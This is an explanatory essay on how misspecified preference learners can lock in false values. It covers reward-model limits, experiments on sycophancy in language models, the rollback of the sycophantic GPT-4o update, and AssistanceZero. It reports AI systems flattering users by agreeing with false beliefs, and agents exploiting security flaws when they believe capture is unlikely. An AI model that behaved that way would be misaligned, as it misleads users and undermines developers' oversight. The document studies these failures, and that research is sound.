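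Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, give further examples that they describe as fairly natural. They warn that even the Dirichlet prior, a standard broad prior over distributions, can fail "if used too aggressively". Lorraine Schwartz proved in 1965 that beliefs converge under certain conditions, which Esponda and Pouzo describe. One is that the prior gives some probability to models within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small. With infinitely many possible outcomes, a model can match the truth closely on every outcome anyone is likely to see, yet the KL divergence between them can still be infinite. A designer who checks only that the prior leaves out nothing obvious may not notice that this condition fails.

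A very large class of models that still omits the truth may not even give good predictions. Grünwald and Langford studied standard Bayesian methods for sorting items into categories, and constructed a problem with infinitely many models in which the learner's error rate stays above the best available rate, however much data it gets.

The amount of computation also grows quickly. To learn from demonstrations, the robot arm needed only 171 hypotheses, which combined 19 sets of weights for three features with nine levels of noise. With 20 features and ten possible weights for each, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that updated a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to process one observation. Practical learners use approximations, which add new assumptions. Gelman and Shalizi favour expanding models where possible, but point out that even the most flexible ones make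 assumptions such as independence and still need checking.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that no prior could be wide enough. An agent can't include in its prior a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent can carry out, so it can't exactly model a world that contains it. The essay quotes the researcher Vanessa Kosoy as saying that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

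A commenter replied that a learner needn't always be able to compute its hypotheses. For example, an unknown function might take a network and return either the size of the largest group in which everyone is connected to everyone else or the size of the largest group in which nobody is connected. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by submitting a network in which everyone is connected to everyone else, because the first function returns the size of the whole network and the second returns 1. Another commenter answered that such cases are rare, and that no class of hypotheses is likely to be practical to write down, feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the universe. This seems right about the universe, but a value learner may need only a good enough description of one person's preferences, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

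### Hypotheses that leave something open

In Kosoy's alternative, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single distribution, and the agent chooses the action with the best worst-case result over the set.

The essay illustrates this with a bet against a very good predictor called Omega. There are two questions, and the answer to each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega picks one of them and offers a bet that pays 1.1 for a correct answer and costs 1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian named Bob assumes that Omega's pick has nothing to do with his answers, so he expects to gain 0.05 per bet. But Omega can foresee his answers and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have answered both correctly, which happens with probability 1/4, so he loses 0.475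 per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian named Ingrid considers every way in which Omega might pick the question. She would lose money by betting in the worst case, so she declines.

Ingrid has an advantage over Bob because she doesn't need a model of how Omega works. But her set still has to contain what Omega actually does, and if it were too narrow, she could lose as he did. A very wide set creates a different problem. Suppose an assistant knows that agreement earns 60% approval and assumes only that honesty earns somewhere between 0% and 100%. It judges honesty by the worst case, 0%, so it always agrees and never finds out that honesty would earn 80%. Its designers would still have to make it try honesty.

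## What has been observed in systems that learn preferences

Most of the learners described so far exist only in proofs and simulations, where someone has specified every model available to the learner. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so researchers can only observe its behaviour and try to work out which explanation fits.

### Six language models in the approval model

Xu and colleagues turned the approval model into a game for six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In each round, a user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the language model either agreed or corrected the user. The language model received a "User Satisfaction Score" of 1 or 0 at random, with one fixed probability for agreeing and another for correcting. The researchers instructed it to maximise the score and to check the history for what had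 earned it.

Xu and colleagues tested a language model on 100 pairs of probabilities in a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs per pair. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and in each round the model saw only its ten most recent results. The researchers treated its choices in the last ten rounds as its settled behaviour.

| Approval of agreeing | Approval of correcting | What the theory predicts | What the language models did |
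|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Always correct the user | Hardly ever agreed, with little variation between runs |
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Always agree | Agreed almost every time |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Settle on either | Varied widely between runs, and often got stuck on agreeing |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Keep switching | Switched more often than anywhere else |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the standard account, in which agents have correct models and simply pick the better action, can't explain these results.

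### What ten remembered results can show

Xu and colleagues treat the history in the prompt as the language model's posterior, citing earlier theoretical work that suggests language models perform a kind of implicit Bayesian inference on their prompts. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) gives reasons for caution. Pretrained language models often fail to infer what a user prefers. Even a model that makes the same choices as a Bayesian may not hold Bayesian beliefs, because many different beliefs lead to the same choice.

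A ten-round memory also prevents permanent lock-in. With the principal who approves of agreement 60% of the time and of honesty 80%, nearly a quarter of assistants with a complete memory end up agreeing forever. An assistant that remembers only its last ten rounds, all spent agreeing, has about a 17% chance of having seen four or fewer approvals, in which case it tries honesty. After ten honest rounds, it remembers none of the earlier agreement. If the principal approved of agreement 95% of the time, that chance would be about three in a million, so an assistant could easily look stuck for 50 rounds. But at either approval rate, the ten-round assistant never accumulates the old evidence that makes a Bayesian hard to correct.

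The short memory might explain the results even without any misspecification. Suppose a learner has a correct model class, with separate estimates for agreeing and correcting that each start from a uniform prior, but remembers only ten rounds. After ten rounds of agreeing, it has forgotten any results from correcting, so its estimate for correcting is back at one half. It then keeps agreeing if more than five of the ten replies won approval. The learner with the single number θ follows the same rule, so both tend to stay with an action that earns more than 50% approval and leave one that earns less.

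An even simpler rule, which requires no beliefs, is to repeat an action after approval and switch after disapproval. This rule switches in 75% of rounds if both actions have a 25% approval rate, and in 25% of rounds if both have a 75% rate. It explains less well why the language models hardly ever agreed when correcting was clearly better, because it would still agree in a quarter of rounds if the approval rate were 25% for agreeing and 75% for correcting.

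The two kinds of learner would choose differently after some histories. Suppose the last ten rounds contain eight agreeing replies, six of them approved, and two corrections, both approved. The learner with the single number counts six results for agreeing and four for correcting, so it agrees. The learner with separate estimates expects 70% approval for agreeing and 75% for correcting, so it corrects the user. The overall rates in the experiment don't show which learner the language models resemble. The models can get stuck on agreeing or keep switching under the theory's conditions, but the experiment doesn't show that a belief in the single number θ is the cause.

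### Agents with beliefs about getting caught

Xu and colleagues' other experiment concerns deception. An agent can report a security flaw, which always earns 10 points, or exploit it, which earns 100 points if the agent isn't caught and loses 100 if it is. If the probability of getting caught is p, exploiting earns 100 − 200p points on average, so reporting is better when p is above 0.45.

In the theory behind the experiment, the agent can only believe that the risk, p, lies within a certain range. If it exploits, its belief settles on the value in that range closest to the true risk. An agent whose range stops at 0.1 will settle on 0.1 even if the true risk is 0.9. It expects to gain 80 points each time but loses 80 on average, and it keeps exploiting. An agent whose whole range lies above 0.45 is always honest, even if there is no risk.

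If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45, the agent may stay honest without ever learning the true risk, since acting honestly gives it no evidence about that risk. Xu and colleagues call this brittle alignment, because the agent might also start out optimistic enough to exploit.

They gave the same six language models these ranges of belief through system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. They then varied the true risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, again with 50 rounds, a ten-round memory and ten runs. "Overconfident" agents exploited nearly every time, even when they were certain to get caught. "Pessimistic" agents almost never did, even when there was no risk. "Conflicted" agents exploited less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely when it passed 0.45.

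The overconfident agents were told that they were hackers, that the risk was below 10%, and that they "rarely update this belief, even after failures", so an agent that kept exploiting was following its instructions. The pessimistic agents were told that safety was their highest priority, which gave them a reason not to exploit however low the risk was. The experiment may therefore measure obedience to the prompt more than the effect of a restricted prior. Asking the agents to estimate the risk before each choice would help separate the two, as would giving them the 10% figure without telling them to ignore failures.

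The conflicted agents' behaviour may again come from their short memory. They were prompted to estimate the risk from how often they had been caught and to keep the estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. If capture is certain, an agent that exploits once sets its estimate at 0.6 and turns honest, but after ten honest rounds it has no record of the capture. If it exploits again each time the record is gone, it will exploit in one round out of eleven, about 9% of the time. A Bayesian with a complete memory would exploit only a finite number of times, because each capture would push its risk estimate further above 0.45.

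Even if the overconfident agents really held their beliefs, their error would be easy to detect. At a true risk of 0.9, each exploit attempt provides on average 1.76 nats of evidence against a belief of 0.1, so four attempts typically favour the truth by about 1,000 to 1. The assistant that always agrees with its principal is much harder to detect because its predictions are correct.

Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that can't form the beliefs that would make an unsafe action look worthwhile. They suggest, for example, a separate module for assessing risk, whose estimates can't fall below a set level. This works if the designers know in advance which action is unsafe. But a value learner has to find out what its principal objects to, and a restriction that rules out the right answer would cause the problem it was meant to prevent.

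### What a reward model leaves out

Companies train chatbots on people's ratings by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, the developers fit a reward model that scores answers to match these choices, and they then train the language model to write answers with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual reward model, which is named after Bradley and Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers,

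P(the rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

This is the noisily rational choice rule for two options with β = 1. It gives each answer a single score, the same for everyone.

Real choices depart from this in several ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences can go in circles. Someone might prefer A to B because it is shorter, B to C because it is more accurate, and C to A because it is friendlier, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that raters also differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Raters scoring answers from 0 to 100 use the scale differently, and *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling their scores produces a model of an average rater who matches none of them.

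*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how differences between raters can affect the ranking of answers. Half the raters are of one type and half of another, and each rater follows the Bradley–Terry rule using their own type's scores.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type of rater | 6 | 1 | 4 |
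| Second type of rater | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average, but a single model fitted to everyone's choices ranks answers by how often they win. Each type of rater almost always picks its own favourite, so answer 2 beats answer 1 only 50.2% of the time, and comparisons with answer 3 can decide the ranking. Answer 1 wins 57% of its comparisons with answer 3, while answer 2 wins 52%. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the answers raters see, answer 2 ranks first. At 4%, answer 1 ranks first, however much more data is collected.

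Shirali and colleagues prove the result for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and say that similar reasoning applies to RLHF. They found the same sensitivity in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. The fitted model's top answer was the second or third choice of each political group, and a modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons produced a different top answer.

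Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person described by such a model a "mythical user". They calculated how much worse off real users could be, on average, than under the best possible policy. The loss depends on b, which measures how closely people's choices follow their preferences and is large when choices contain little noise. For large b, RLHF can reduce average utility by a factor of about b or more in the worst case, and by a factor that grows exponentially with b if the language model has to stay close to its original behaviour. An alternative called Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, limits the factor to about b/2. Typical losses may be far smaller than these worst cases.

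### Preferences that never come up for comparison

The answers that people compare usually come from language models, so the models help determine which preferences anyone can learn. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday requests. They had generated some of the answers with language models and curated them by hand to reflect particular values, such as traditional or secular ones. They then gave the same requests to 21 language models.

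People's preferences differed widely within every country, but the language models' English answers nearly all leaned the same way and matched only 41% of those preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of these sets contained any that leaned towards traditional values, so a rater who wanted such an answer usually had no way to show it.

Standard training methods couldn't learn these preferences from the resulting comparisons, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four answers reflecting diverse values, the share of answer sets that included a traditional answer rose to 60%, and all the training methods got better at learning the missing preferences.

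The household assistant that never offers coffee has the same problem, which researchers have measured in real language models. The fix also resembles the forced honest trials, because it makes the system produce answers it would rarely give by itself. Someone must still suspect that the usual answers leave something out.

### Ratings that reward agreement

A reward model can predict raters' choices perfectly and still be wrong about what is good for them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this leads to sycophancy. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with a user's false belief, a well-fitting reward model gives those answers higher scores. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(pressure × score), where pressure is how hard the developers push for high scores, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

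Suppose a language model agrees with a false claim half the time, and agreeing answers all score one point more than corrections. A pressure of 1 raises the agreement rate to 73%, and a pressure of 3 raises it to 95%. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, a pressure of 1 would raise the rate to just 2.7%, so pressure has much less effect on a model that already corrects the claim almost every time.

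Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions to which they had added a user's mistaken opinion. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers also tested generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others.

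On most questions, the reward models scored truthful answers higher, and harder optimization helped. On the rest, the error came from treating a rater's choice as a sign of what serves the user. Fitting the reward model more closely to raters' choices would not remove this error, because the model already predicts those choices accurately. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers that agree with false beliefs, but this requires a reliable way to detect such agreement.

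### One estimate that developers can replace

A reward model is misspecified in much the same way as the learners in the theory, but developers fit it by maximum likelihood, which yields a single set of scores rather than a posterior. With plenty of data, these scores approach those of the best-fitting model, on which a Bayesian's beliefs would also concentrate, so the theory still helps predict what the reward model learns.

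The single estimate gives the trained system no reason to defer to its user. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that RLHF doesn't encourage a chatbot to remain uncertain about what a user wants, because it rewards the next answer and so discourages clarifying questions.

Reward models also learn in batches. Developers usually fit one and then hold it fixed while they train the language model. A user's complaint doesn't change the reward model unless the developers add it to the data and refit the model. A self-reinforcing loop can therefore form only from one batch to the next, if the newly trained language model writes the answers that raters compare for the next reward model.

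Developers can break this loop in ways that a Bayesian learner can't, but they first have to decide that something is wrong. They can then discard old data, add features, or start again with a different kind of model. When the shop assistant's principal became harder to please after 1,000 days, a Bayesian learner needed about 360 more days to catch up. Developers who fitted a new model to only the last 100 days of answers would typically notice the change within 100 days.

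### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's developers had to make such a decision in April 2025, after they updated GPT-4o, then the language model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

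ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own questions, so their ratings may be especially prone to the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the question themselves, since a person who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that shares it. The conjecture hasn't been tested by Shapira and colleagues, and OpenAI presents its own explanation as an early assessment.

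OpenAI mostly missed the problem in its checks before the launch. The new version did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but that test relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences and how much they used ChatGPT, so it had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Some expert testers did report that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

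The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff had concluded from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. They changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The correction came from OpenAI's staff rather than from GPT-4o's own learning, and more thumbs ratings of the same kind might have strengthened the error. The staff compared the model's behaviour with a standard that the ratings didn't contain, and they had an older version to go back to. This is close to the separate stop that Carey recommends, except that people had to notice the problem first and millions of users had already received the update. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even if the measurements look good.

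The case shows that a system can pass every test based on its own feedback while getting worse by its developers' standards. It isn't an example of lock-in, because the staff intervened within days.

### Personal assistants and recommender systems

An assistant that remembers one user for years would resemble the learner in the theory more closely than a chatbot that treats everyone alike. It would serve one person, keep a growing record of what they say, and influence what they say next through its replies. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* argues for more personal systems because a single default can't suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

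OpenAI found that personal memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it does so in general. This fits the worry about lock-in, since an assistant that records a user's mistaken opinion may go on agreeing with it. But memory could also have this effect without any learning about preferences, if the stored opinion gives the assistant one more thing to agree with.

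A recommender system suggests films, songs or posts and learns from what people pick. People can only pick from what it shows them, so it too shapes its own evidence. Suppose it infers from a few early choices that someone dislikes documentaries and stops suggesting them. It will then get no evidence that it was wrong. Showing a few random items would help, and so would giving less weight to old choices. But the misspecified approval model suggests that a few random items may not be enough if the system also treats every comedy the person watches as evidence against documentaries.

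Robots that help with physical tasks can also commit too early to a single guess about what the person is trying to do. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) criticises an earlier system, CASPER, for this and proposes keeping several hypotheses and refining them as the person acts. This protects against choosing the wrong hypothesis too soon, but not against all the hypotheses being wrong.

### An assistant that learns from corrections

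AssistanceZero is the closest anyone in this literature has come to a working version of the assistance games that started the debate about deference. Laidlaw and colleagues created an assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the player's plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the player will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to plan its own moves.

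The AI assistant learns from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the others. Players needed significantly fewer actions with its help than without it. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate one.

To predict how people behave, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of a human player. Two of the models assumed that players act almost optimally, and both predicted real players' actions very badly. One of these was close to the usual noisily rational rule. The most useful model combined planning with imitation of the recorded players. Assistants trained with one model of the player usually still helped when the researchers paired them with a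 different one, so moderate errors about human behaviour didn't make them useless.

This is encouraging, but the setting is favourable. The network gives some probability to every type of block at every location, so it rules out almost no plans at the start, much as Russell recommends. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. A player's correction also points to a definite mistake. The assistant starts afresh with each house, so it can't accumulate years of misleading evidence, and nobody in the study tried to switch it off.

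AssistanceZero's belief only approximates a Bayesian posterior. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that AssistanceZero works well in practice but has no proof that it plays optimally.

An assistant that only watches people carry out a task cannot identify some of their goals. Filling a kettle, for example, is equally useful for making tea and coffee. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that, for this reason, there is a limit to how well the standard way of inferring goals can work in some assistance games. In their solution, the person chooses actions that reveal the goal, and the robot interprets them as hints. The robot can then work out the goal in a single step, which they confirmed in a simple block-building task. But the method still relies on an assumption about people, namely that they are giving hints,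 and a robot may be confidently wrong when they aren't.

### Which conditions for lock-in these systems meet

A learner locks in false values only if its model class leaves out something important and its actions shape its evidence. The lock-in becomes hard to reverse if old evidence also builds up.

| System | Do its models leave out something important? | Do its actions shape its evidence? | Does old evidence build up? |
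|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in Xu and colleagues' approval game | Unclear, since a short memory could explain the results | Yes | No, they see only ten results |
| Chatbots trained with a single reward model | Yes, differences between people and the gap between ratings and interests | Yes, if the chatbot writes the answers that people compare | Only if developers keep the old data |
| Assistants that remember one user | Probably, as with any practical model of a person | Yes | Yes, for as long as they keep the record |
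| Recommender systems | Probably, for the same reason | Yes | Depends on how they weight old choices |
| AssistanceZero | Hardly any plans, but some of how people behave | Yes | Only while building one house |

Assistants with a lasting memory of one person deserve the most attention because they could meet all three conditions. Widely used chatbots meet only the first two, because their developers can replace the reward model.

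None of the experiments described here measured lock-in itself. To measure it, researchers would need a learner that keeps its beliefs for a long time, gathers its own evidence, and has a principal with a known preference outside the learner's model class. They would then count how many corrections it took to change the learner's behaviour permanently. AssistanceZero would be a good starting point. Researchers could let it remember a player from one house to the next, give that player a preference that was absent from its training houses, and test whether it still learned from a broken block after a hundred houses.
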